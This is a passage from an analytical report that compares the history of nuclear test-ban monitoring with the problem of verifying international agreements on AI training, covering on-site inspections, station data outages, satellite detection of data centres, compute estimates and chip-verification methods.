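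Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They may search a continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The inspection can last 60 days, and the council can extend it by up to 70 more. The host may close off small areas to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

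The inspectors' methods follow from what an underground explosion leaves behind:

| Trace | How inspectors look for it |
|---|---|
| Disturbed ground, craters, new roads or tunnels | Flights over the area, visual search, infrared and other images |
| Aftershocks near the explosion | Temporary seismometers |
| Radioactive particles and gas | Gamma-ray measurements, samples of soil, water, air and gas from the ground |
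| A cavity or broken rock | Artificial seismic waves, measurements of gravity, magnetism and electrical resistance |
| Debris in the melted rock | Drilling, which needs a further vote by the council |

Some of these traces fade quickly, so the treaty sets short deadlines. Aftershocks become rarer within days or weeks. Argon-37, one of the most useful gases, forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the rock. It has few other sources, but half of it decays in about 35 days. Cavities and buried debris last much longer, so an inspection years after a test could still find them if it searched the right place.

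In 2020, the difficulty would have been finding the right place to inspect. The CTBTO's two positions are 59 km apart, so even an inspection area of the maximum size could not include both. It also could not include the test site and either position. The United States would have needed a more accurate location, or other evidence pointing to a particular tunnel, before an inspection was likely to succeed.

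Osugi suggests that another part of the treaty might have prevented the suspicion. The provision encourages states to announce in advance any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more. A chemical explosion that produced the 2020 signal would probably have been far smaller, so China would have had no reason to announce it.

### Why nobody can order an inspection

Only a party to the treaty can request an inspection, and only the Executive Council can approve one. The right to request an inspection and the council itself will not exist until all the required states have ratified the treaty and it is in force. Until then, the CTBTO is legally a preparatory body that can record events anywhere but cannot send inspectors to a country that does not invite them. The United States and China have not ratified the treaty, so both help prevent an inspection that could test the American charge.

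Governments can still invite each other to visit their test sites. According to SWP, the Biden administration invited China, Russia, France and Britain to send observers to the Nevada test site, but China and Russia declined. Rodgers and Bermudez recommend reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese sites. When a reporter asked Yeaw about a joint experiment like the one in 1988, he said talks might cover ways to verify tests. He added that the United States had sent diplomatic cables to China and Russia about its concerns.

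### The exercise in Namibia

The CTBTO has no power to carry out inspections, but it has been rehearsing them. It held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and its third runs from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in the Erongo region of Namibia. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 people are taking part, including experts whom member states have nominated to act as inspectors. They have set up a temporary base in Swakopmund with about 150 tonnes of equipment.

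The inspectors are investigating a fictional suspected test. Hartman (2026) reports in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that they are searching about 900 square kilometres for sites the organisers have planted. The area is close to the legal maximum, so the exercise is a fair test of whether a team can cover that much ground in the time allowed. Summers and Bramnik describe plans in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* for support centres in Vienna and at the CTBTO's test centre in Seibersdorf, Austria. *Science* reported in February that the CTBTO also planned to try out sensors for finding underground cavities, which would be most useful after a decoupled test.

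Outside evaluators are watching how the teams work, and the exercise should reveal faults in equipment and procedures. But the organisers know what they buried and where, and Namibia volunteered to host it. A government under suspicion might delay equipment at the border or argue over every closed building while the radioactive argon decayed.

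## How monitoring fared when relations broke down

Distant seismic monitoring needs no permission from the country being monitored, so it has generally survived political crises better than inspections have. Stations inside that country have a more mixed record. The best-known gap in Russian data was in readings from instruments that sample the air.

### From the U-2 to the missile crisis

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, and Eisenhower stopped the flights. Seismic waves from the Soviet Union still reached American instruments outside its borders. The test-ban talks in Geneva also continued, though they remained deadlocked over inspections.

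The U-2 had taken off from Pakistan and was heading for Norway. Khrushchev threatened to attack bases that supported such flights. A country that hosts monitoring equipment for someone else therefore takes a risk of its own. Norway accepted that risk in 1968, when its parliament approved the large American-funded array.

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union started again on 1 September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later, so the monitors had more explosions to record. Better monitoring would not have saved the moratorium, because the Soviet government had announced that it was going to test.

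The United States and the Soviet Union both set off nuclear explosions even during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN) kept growing, but the plan for stations on Soviet soil failed three months after the crisis, when the test-ban talks ended.

### The freeze of 1979–85

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter shelved SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a comprehensive test ban since 1977, but those talks stopped in 1980. The Soviet Union had agreed in principle to host special seismic stations to help monitor the ban, but nobody built them.

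Monitoring from outside the Soviet Union continued. The array in Norway kept recording Soviet tests, and the experts' group in Geneva kept meeting and held its first worldwide trial in 1984. The Reagan administration relied on seismic records made abroad when it accused Moscow of breaking the 150-kiloton limit. Hostility may have affected how officials interpreted the data, but it did not cut off their access to it.

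Monitoring from a third country can still fail if that country stops hosting it. The United States lost two listening posts in Iran because of the 1979 revolution. The posts had intercepted radio signals from Soviet missile tests, and those signals still crossed the Soviet border after the posts were lost.

### The Russian stations that stopped after Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at Nyonoksa, a Russian weapons test site on the White Sea, killed at least five people. Relations were already poor. Six days earlier the United States had left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of violating it (U.S. Department of State, *Executive Summary of Findings on Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control*, 2020). *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that American analysts thought a nuclear-powered cruise missile had exploded, and that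 the Kremlin's spokesman later appeared to confirm this.

The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* reports that one seismic and three infrasound stations recorded the blast. In Severodvinsk, 25 km away, radiation at one monitor briefly rose to about 18 times its normal level.

Two days after the accident, some of Russia's seven radionuclide stations in the International Monitoring System (IMS) stopped sending data. By 13 August only two were still transmitting. Russian officials blamed communication and network problems. Two of the five that had stopped, Peleduy and Bilibino, were transmitting again by 20 August and sending the backlog of data.

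The CTBTO's head published a simulation in which air from the accident reached the station at Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on 11 August and Zalesovo on 13 August. All three stopped transmitting, and Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna, told DW that this pattern could mean someone had switched them off deliberately. The stations at Peleduy and Bilibino also stopped transmitting, but they are much farther east, and the simulated air had not reached that region by 13 August, so their outages fit the pattern less well.

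Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, cites a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. This is a good argument against coincidence, but it does not rule out a fault in a shared network, which is roughly what Russia claimed.

If Russia was hiding something, it was probably the design of the missile's engine. The United States receives the stations' data, and the mix of radioactive substances in the air could have revealed something about the engine. Russia's weather service later reported four such substances in Severodvinsk, including strontium-91 and barium-140. They confirmed that the accident involved nuclear fission, but Pollack notes that little else could be learned from them.

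Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, called sending data "strictly voluntary" and said that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. His position had some legal basis, since the treaty is not in force. Stations abroad could do little to make up for the missing data because, in the model described by DW, the air travelled almost entirely over Russian territory.

### Missing data from China

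In April 2020 the U.S. Department of State accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data" from its IMS stations. It listed this among several reasons for concern about activity at the Lop Nor test site.

The CTBTO gave a more routine explanation. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) quotes the CTBTO's spokeswoman as saying that the stations stopped transmitting in 2018, after the CTBTO had finished testing and certifying them. All five resumed in August 2019, after the CTBTO and the Chinese operators had agreed on contracts for running them.

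The American government partly conceded this. The Washington Times (2020) quotes the full version of the report, which acknowledges "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data but says the United States could not rule out forbidden tests. The next year's report left out the accusation about the missing data, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

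In a February 2026 briefing, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) repeats a withdrawn allegation that China was blocking seismic data in 2020, and infers that the evidence for the disputed event of June 2020 probably came from American sensors. But the CTBTO says the Chinese stations were transmitting again by then, and the record that American officials cited came from Makanchi in Kazakhstan.

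China was therefore probably not hiding a test, although a contract dispute would also be a convenient excuse. The gap lasted more than a year, far longer than the outages at Peleduy and Bilibino. Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern* reported that the interruptions added to American suspicions, so the gap harmed China too.

### What survived the war in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in late 2023. According to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), it remained a signatory and kept the domestic laws that implement the treaty. In November 2026 Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, told Kommersant that Russia was still running its monitoring stations and sending their data to Vienna. He had visited the newest station earlier that year. Russian experts were also taking part in the inspection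 exercise in Namibia.

Floyd has good reason to praise a country whose cooperation he needs, but member states receive the data and would notice a long gap.

Other arrangements with Russia did much worse. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The U.S. Department of State still certified at the end of 2019 that Russia was complying. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

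| Arrangement | What the monitored state had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New START inspections | Admit each team of inspectors | Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 |
| Open Skies Treaty (unarmed observation flights) | Accept each flight | Russia restricted some flights; the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| On-site yield measurements under the 1990 protocol | Announce the test in advance | The United States never used them on a Soviet or Russian weapons test |
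| IMS stations in Russia | Keep the stations running and transmitting | Still sending data in November 2026, after the gap of 2019 |
| Seismic stations outside Russia | Nothing | Kept recording |

The Open Skies Treaty shows how a host country can weaken a monitoring agreement without leaving it. Kimball reports American complaints that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, kept them away from part of the Georgian border and refused one over a military exercise in September 2019. By the spring of 2020, Russia had allowed a flight over Kaliningrad and promised to stop objecting to flights over major exercises, but the United States still left the treaty.

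The 1990 protocol has a different weakness, which is that one state can measure another's test on site only if the testing state first gives notice. The U.S. Department of State suspects that Russia has carried out very small tests without the required notice, which would have kept the United States from using its rights. Russia denies conducting such tests.

Russia's seismic stations may have outlasted New START inspections partly because the host must agree to each inspection, while a station keeps transmitting until someone decides to stop it. Another likely reason is that inspectors visited missile and bomber bases, which are far more sensitive than a seismic vault.

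### The threats to resume testing

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. Four days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the planned tests as "non-critical explosions", which would test the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear detonation (Losey 2025, *Experts*). But at about the same time Trump told a television interviewer that Russia and China were testing and that "we're gonna test also", according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

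The United States then distanced itself from the treaty. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira report that in 2025 it was the only country to vote against a UN committee's resolution on the CTBT, explaining that it was not pursuing ratification. New START expired in the first week of February 2026, the same week that Washington accused China of the 2020 test, according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. In March, Thomas DiNanno, who had made the accusation, was asked about testing in the atmosphere. He said "We're still assessing" and that he had not been in any discussions about it (Salem 2026, *State Department arms control head*).

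Russia has made its testing conditional on what others do. In November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, its representative to international organisations in Vienna, told Kommersant that Russia was keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States or another state tested. He added that the Americans had offered no proof for their accusations. A few days earlier the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said Trump planned a summit with Russia and China on nuclear weapons.

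The network kept growing despite this. The CTBTO certified the last Russian station shortly after Russia withdrew its ratification, and the last American one in October 2026, nearly a year after Trump's order. Both governments finished building their part of the system while moving away from the treaty it was built to verify. The United States has been less reliable in its payments to the CTBTO.

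### Monitoring can survive without restraint

Monitors kept recording underground tests for three decades after the 1963 treaty, so a working network does not mean that states have stopped testing.

Limits can also stay in place after inspections end. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it promised to keep observing the treaty's numerical limits, although American inspectors could no longer check whether it did.

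The record since 1996 is more encouraging. Floyd told the UN in August 2026 that fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 had taken place in the past three decades, The Korea Times reported. North Korea is the only state definitely known to have tested since 1998, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*. If the American accusations against Russia and China are true, those countries also conducted tests too small for the network to identify.

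It is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to monitoring. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) points out that computer simulations and experiments without a chain reaction have let the United States, France and Britain modernise their weapons without nuclear tests. The United States also has less to gain from new tests than its rivals, because it had already carried out 1,054 by 1992. Experts told Losey that a return to testing would let other countries catch up.

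Floyd fears a "domino effect" if one major power tests a nuclear weapon. The monitoring stations would record the explosions, but they could not stop the next country from testing.

### Which features helped monitoring survive?

Seven features of seismic monitoring could explain why so much of it lasted. Each has counterexamples.

Distant monitoring continued through every crisis from 1960 on, and the best explanation is that the signal leaves the territory of the country being monitored. The U-2 had to enter Soviet airspace to take photographs, while a seismometer could record Soviet tests from Norway. But the loss of the listening posts in Iran shows that monitors also need somewhere to receive the signal. Some signals never leave the country, like most of the radioactive air from Nyonoksa, and others fade before they reach a distant station, like the waves from a small muffled test.

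**Many stations in different states have overlapping coverage.** Losing the data from Nilore in 1998 did little to hide Pakistan's tests, because so many stations abroad recorded them. PISM counts at least 40 American intelligence stations in addition to the 170 seismic stations planned for the IMS. Overlap helps least with small events, such as the disputed signal in 2020, which was about the size a state would choose for a test if it wanted to cheat. Only Makanchi recorded that signal well, so losing that station could have left outsiders with almost no data on it.

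**Seismometers reveal little beyond the explosion itself.** A seismometer can record an explosion without revealing how an engine or a warhead works, whereas an air sample may contain clues to the design. This could explain why Russia might have tolerated seismic stations but not radionuclide stations in August 2019. Even so, the yield of a test can be sensitive. The Soviet Union had the American seismometers near Semipalatinsk switched off during its own tests in 1987.

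**Seismic data are useful for ordinary science.** Free instruments and earthquake records brought many countries into the WWSSN, but not the Eastern Bloc or China. Being a research station did not protect Nilore in 1998. Scientific benefits seem to attract countries that have no strong objection to monitoring, but to matter much less to a country with something to hide.

**Hosts run the stations.** This probably makes a monitoring arrangement easier to start, but also easier to interrupt. Russia can accept 32 IMS facilities more easily because Russians operate them and no foreigners need to live there. But a host can also stop sending data, and Ryabkov claimed this right in 2019.

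**The CTBTO keeps its data separate from verdicts.** In February 2026 it reported two small events near Lop Nor without saying what caused them, and both the United States and China remained in the organisation. Yet in 2019 Russia accused the CTBTO of meddling merely for telling the public that data were missing. National monitoring systems have also survived without this separation. In the 1980s the American government collected the records, judged them and accused Moscow, but its stations kept working.

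**Capability is publicly known.** A published detection limit lets outsiders judge what a lack of signals means. The CTBTO publishes its 500-tonne limit, and Floyd told Kommersant that the IMS will never detect explosions with yields close to zero. Critics can use this openness against the treaty. Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state, argued that undetectable tests make it "basically a fig leaf", according to TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*. The classified American system has operated since the 1940s, so a monitoring system can survive without making its capability public.

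These cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, and several features usually occur together. Distant seismic stations need no access and reveal little about a weapon's design, while New START inspections needed access to sensitive bases. Comparing the two cannot show whether access or sensitivity explains how each fared.

Nyonoksa comes closer to a fair test because the same government hosted different kinds of sensors under the same treaty. But seismic waves reach stations within minutes, before an official has time to react, whereas the air from Nyonoksa took two days to reach Dubna. Russia may have interrupted the radionuclide data because they were more revealing, or simply because it had time to. Pakistan knew in advance when it would test, so the speed of seismic waves did not protect the data from Nilore.

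## What an outside observer can see of AI development

An underground explosion sends seismic waves across borders whether or not the tester wants it to. AI development gives outsiders much less to observe. Developers of the largest models use big data centres, which are hard to hide. But a monitor would most want to detect training, in which a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model to set its internal numbers. From outside, training looks much like the other work the same chips do.

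### Finding the data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation finds large AI data centres. Its staff start with company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and then study satellite images. They look for cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County and found buildings on freshly cleared land. They confirmed this by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana.

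According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site it tracked in November was in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Observers may therefore have a year or more of warning before the computing starts.

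Satellite images can also expose a false claim. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows an image from less than three weeks earlier in which part of the foundations was still missing. However, the paper, whose author had also worked on Epoch AI's project, describes such images as poorly suited to finding unknown data centres.

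Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a range of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites of 100 megawatts or more, mostly in the United States, and many smaller sites have gone unnoticed.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Smaller sites are harder to identify because their cooling equipment is much like that of ordinary commercial buildings. The figure resembles a seismic detection threshold, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one experimental image-classification program, which missed all four sites under 10 megawatts in its sample. An owner could also make a larger site harder to find.

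Chip sales provide a separate check, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is.

### Training, serving users or something else

Observers who have found a data centre may still not know what kind of computing it does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Infrared images may show that a site is in use, because constantly running chips keep its temperature nearly steady all day.

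Electricity records, if the power company shares them, show a data center's high and steady demand, but cryptocurrency mines have much the same pattern. The US government has identified 137 mines in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, about ten times that of the New Carlisle data center.

Distinguishing training from serving users is harder still. The same chips can do both, and both turn electricity into heat. A site can also do several jobs at once for different customers. Epoch AI lists the AI company Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). An observer who assumed the owner was using the chips would have attributed the computing to the wrong developer.

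Explosions and earthquakes move rock differently, so seismologists can tell them apart by comparing P waves with S waves or surface waves. Observers of a data centre cannot make a comparable pair of measurements from a distance. Researchers hope to recognise training with monitoring devices inside data centres, but this requires the owner's cooperation.

In the Kara Sea case of 1997, activity at Russia's test site raised suspicions of a nuclear test, but seismic records showed that those suspicions were wrong. Observers watching a data centre have no equivalent record against which to check their suspicions.

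### From cooling fans to computation

Capacity is easier to estimate than use. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in an image, estimates the capacity of each from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, and calculates:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, the cooling capacity estimated from seven cooling towers with two fans each was 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in a permit for the site works out to about 212 megawatts.

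Such close agreement is not typical. Epoch AI says about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% are within a factor of about 1.7, which is similar to the factor of 1.62 that Sykes and Ekstrom gave for the Soviet test of 1988. The true error could be larger, because Epoch AI adjusted its cooling model to fit some of the reference values it used for checking. Misidentifying equipment can also make an estimate badly wrong. When Epoch AI's staff mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1,500 megawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size.

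The next step is to convert power to computing capacity, which Epoch AI expresses as the equivalent number of H100 chips. The conversion depends on which chips a site uses, as these three sites show. The figures for the two American sites come from Epoch AI's database, and those for the Chinese site come from its *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
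|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 | about 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | about 790 |
| Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | about 480 |

Horinger, in China, has 18% of the power of Colossus 2, in Tennessee, but only 7% of its computing capacity, because it uses Huawei's less efficient chips. An analyst who applied Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power to Horinger would get a figure about two and a half times too high. Analysts made an error of about the same size when they used the Nevada formula for Soviet explosions. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner had bought by the time the site opened, so identifying the chips is partly guesswork.

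The amount of computing per megawatt also changes with time. The record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record power capacity has doubled about every ten months. At those rates, a megawatt at the record-holding site provides about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier.

The number of chips sets an upper limit on how much computation a site can do in a given time. One H100 can perform at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) per second in the 8-bit format that Epoch AI assumes for training. For Colossus 2 over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the limit is:

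1,112,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations

A real training run would achieve less, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals from researchers for an AI treaty that would ban training above a fixed amount of computation. The proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At full speed, Colossus 2 could pass 10²⁶ operations in under 13 hours.

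An error of a factor of 1.7 in the site's capacity therefore matters little compared with the uncertainty about how much of its time the site spends on training, which could be anything from none to all of it. In the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, by contrast, only the size of the explosions was in doubt.

An upper limit is more useful for ruling things out. Horinger could perform at most about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, so nobody could have used 10²⁸ operations to train a model there in that time. This reasoning fails if a developer spreads one training run over several sites, which improving distributed training methods allow.

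### A limit that loses its meaning

At a given test site, the relation between an explosion's yield and its seismic magnitude (mb) stays the same, so a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk would produce the same magnitude today as in 1976. But the same amount of computation can produce a more capable AI model over time, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train.

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations because they consider models of that size dangerous. If efficiency improves threefold each year, three years later a developer can train an equally capable model with:

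10²⁶ / 3³ = 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 4 × 10²⁴

The developer would need only about 4% of the permitted computation. Governments would have to cut the limit to 1/27 of its original level to preserve its original meaning. The equivalent in nuclear testing would be if, after three years, a 5.6-kiloton bomb could do everything that a 150-kiloton bomb had done, while producing a much weaker seismic signal.

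Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes 2.83-fold from earlier work, equivalent to a doubling every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that had reached a given capability with less computation than any before them. It reports yearly gains from twofold to 400-fold, but it has few data points and calls the method quite unreliable. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the range of published estimates as three- to sixtyfold.

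| Source of the estimate | Gain per year | Computation that matches 10²⁶ after three years |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Earlier work quoted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.83 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 | 10²³ |
| Barnett's range | 3 to 60 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ to 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The highest figure in the last column is 27,000 times the lowest, so nobody could choose a limit today and know what it would mean in three years.

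A single yearly figure may also mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large models more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The finding relies on extrapolation, but if it is right, developers with little computing power gain less each year than the averages suggest, which would give monitors more time.

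It might also mean that limiting computation would slow the search for better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated what share of past innovations would have been possible under various caps, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. But it counted all innovations equally, regardless of importance. If two of them account for most of the gain, a cap's effect depends largely on whether it would have stopped those two.

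Developers can also make a model more capable without a large new training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they can let the model compute for longer before answering, or train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. They can also fine-tune an existing model (train it further on selected data), which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. So even a perfect measurement of the original training run would not establish what the finished system could do.

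*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that experts regularly revise the limit, lowering it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before. This would be like recalibrating the yield formula every year. The revisions would work only if the experts learned about the improvements, and developers have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret.

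The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the safety report, so the most ambitious projects need larger and larger data centres, which outsiders can find. But matching an older model takes less and less computation, and could eventually be done at sites too small to recognise in satellite images.

### What intelligence agencies might add

Most of this evidence falls under national technical means, since outsiders can collect it without the monitored state's help. Researchers disagree about how far other intelligence could fill the gaps. Scher and Thiergart rate visual and infrared satellite monitoring as highly feasible within a year. They also suggest adapting agencies' existing methods for detecting underground construction.

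In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) also propose using information from suppliers, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. They think satellite images would be especially useful alongside inspections of suspect sites, but concede that a hidden data centre with good security would be hard to find with these methods.

Barnett is more hopeful about detecting a secret programme through its researchers than through its buildings. Relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so a government might find it hard to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. This is plausible, although watching for recruitment would help less if AI systems took over much of the research. A developer using well-known methods also might not need the best researchers.

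Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as limits get lower, the search for undeclared computing will fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared sites does. They acknowledge that agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the paper's public sources suggest, and that whistleblowers could help. Outsiders cannot check how well such methods work, just as they could not check the classified American seismic network.

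Secret intelligence is also hard to use in public. After the American charge against China, outsiders such as NORSAR could at least examine the seismic signal. A government that accused a rival of secretly training a model might have only an informer or an intercepted message as evidence, and could not reveal either to other states without risking the source.

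## Which cooperative arrangements AI monitoring could copy

Outsiders can find many of the largest AI data centres, but they need help from the owner or the host government to learn what the chips inside are doing. Test-ban monitoring relied on several kinds of cooperation that an AI agreement could copy.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the checks in three kinds of nuclear agreement: test bans, limits on American and Soviet weapons, and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, though few states had tried to cheat it. Weaker systems did fail. Before 1991, Iraq came close to building a bomb through secret work in buildings next to the declared nuclear sites that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors were checking.

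Baker's lessons for AI are that researchers should develop ways to check AI chips without exposing the data on them, and that states should set up a limited system early and leave room to strengthen it. Test-ban monitoring grew this way, starting with stations and leaving inspections for later. Baker is optimistic only about monitoring training on large numbers of specialised chips, and that optimism depends on research that was far from finished in 2023. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, a company such a system would cover.

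### What exists so far

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates simpler checks on where exported chips have gone, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* covers physical inspection. The table combines their assessments.

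| Method | What it would involve | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit and check the chips | Usable now, but labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Video tour | An auditor directs staff through the building remotely | Relatively established |
| Location from signal delay | A server times a chip's replies | New |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of what they compute | Some features are common; using them for verification poses unsolved problems |
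| Network taps | Devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Monitors compare total use with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |

Locating a chip by signal delay resembles locating an earthquake by arrival times. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply:

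greatest possible distance = (round-trip time × signal speed) / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

### Joint trials before a treaty

Scientists and governments tried out test-ban monitoring long before a comprehensive treaty existed, for example in the worldwide data exchange of 1984 and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the 1988 experiment to argue that rivals can develop verification tools together while competing over the technology itself. The experiment is a useful precedent for AI because each side let the other bring instruments into a secret site.

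*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that a government is more likely to trust a tool that its own experts helped develop. In a modest first trial, one team could run an undeclared job on a small group of chips while the other tried to detect it, and neither would need to use a secret model. The same paper warns that joint work might still reveal details of a model that would help a rival, or expose a site's security arrangements. Visa problems could also hinder joint work, as they did when NRDC invited Soviet seismologists to Nevada.

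### A network with other uses

The WWSSN attracted hosts by giving them free instruments for earthquake research. Some AI monitoring tools also have uses besides monitoring. Security features in chips protect against cyberattacks, so some are already common. Location checks would help enforce export rules, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes this use as a chance to test tools that a later AI treaty might need.

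However, export enforcement is unlikely to persuade the country it targets to cooperate. China would probably see a location check as part of American policy against it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a better offer, which is to check how exported chips are used instead of banning sales to whole countries. Access to better chips could then attract countries to host monitoring, as free seismographs did in the 1960s.

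American policy is moving the other way. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If China does not want the chips, it has little reason to accept monitoring in return for them.

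The WWSSN's openness would be even harder to copy, because a data centre's records contain customers' requests and company secrets. Independent researchers would still have to rely mostly on public evidence such as satellite images.

### Host-run equipment that signs its data

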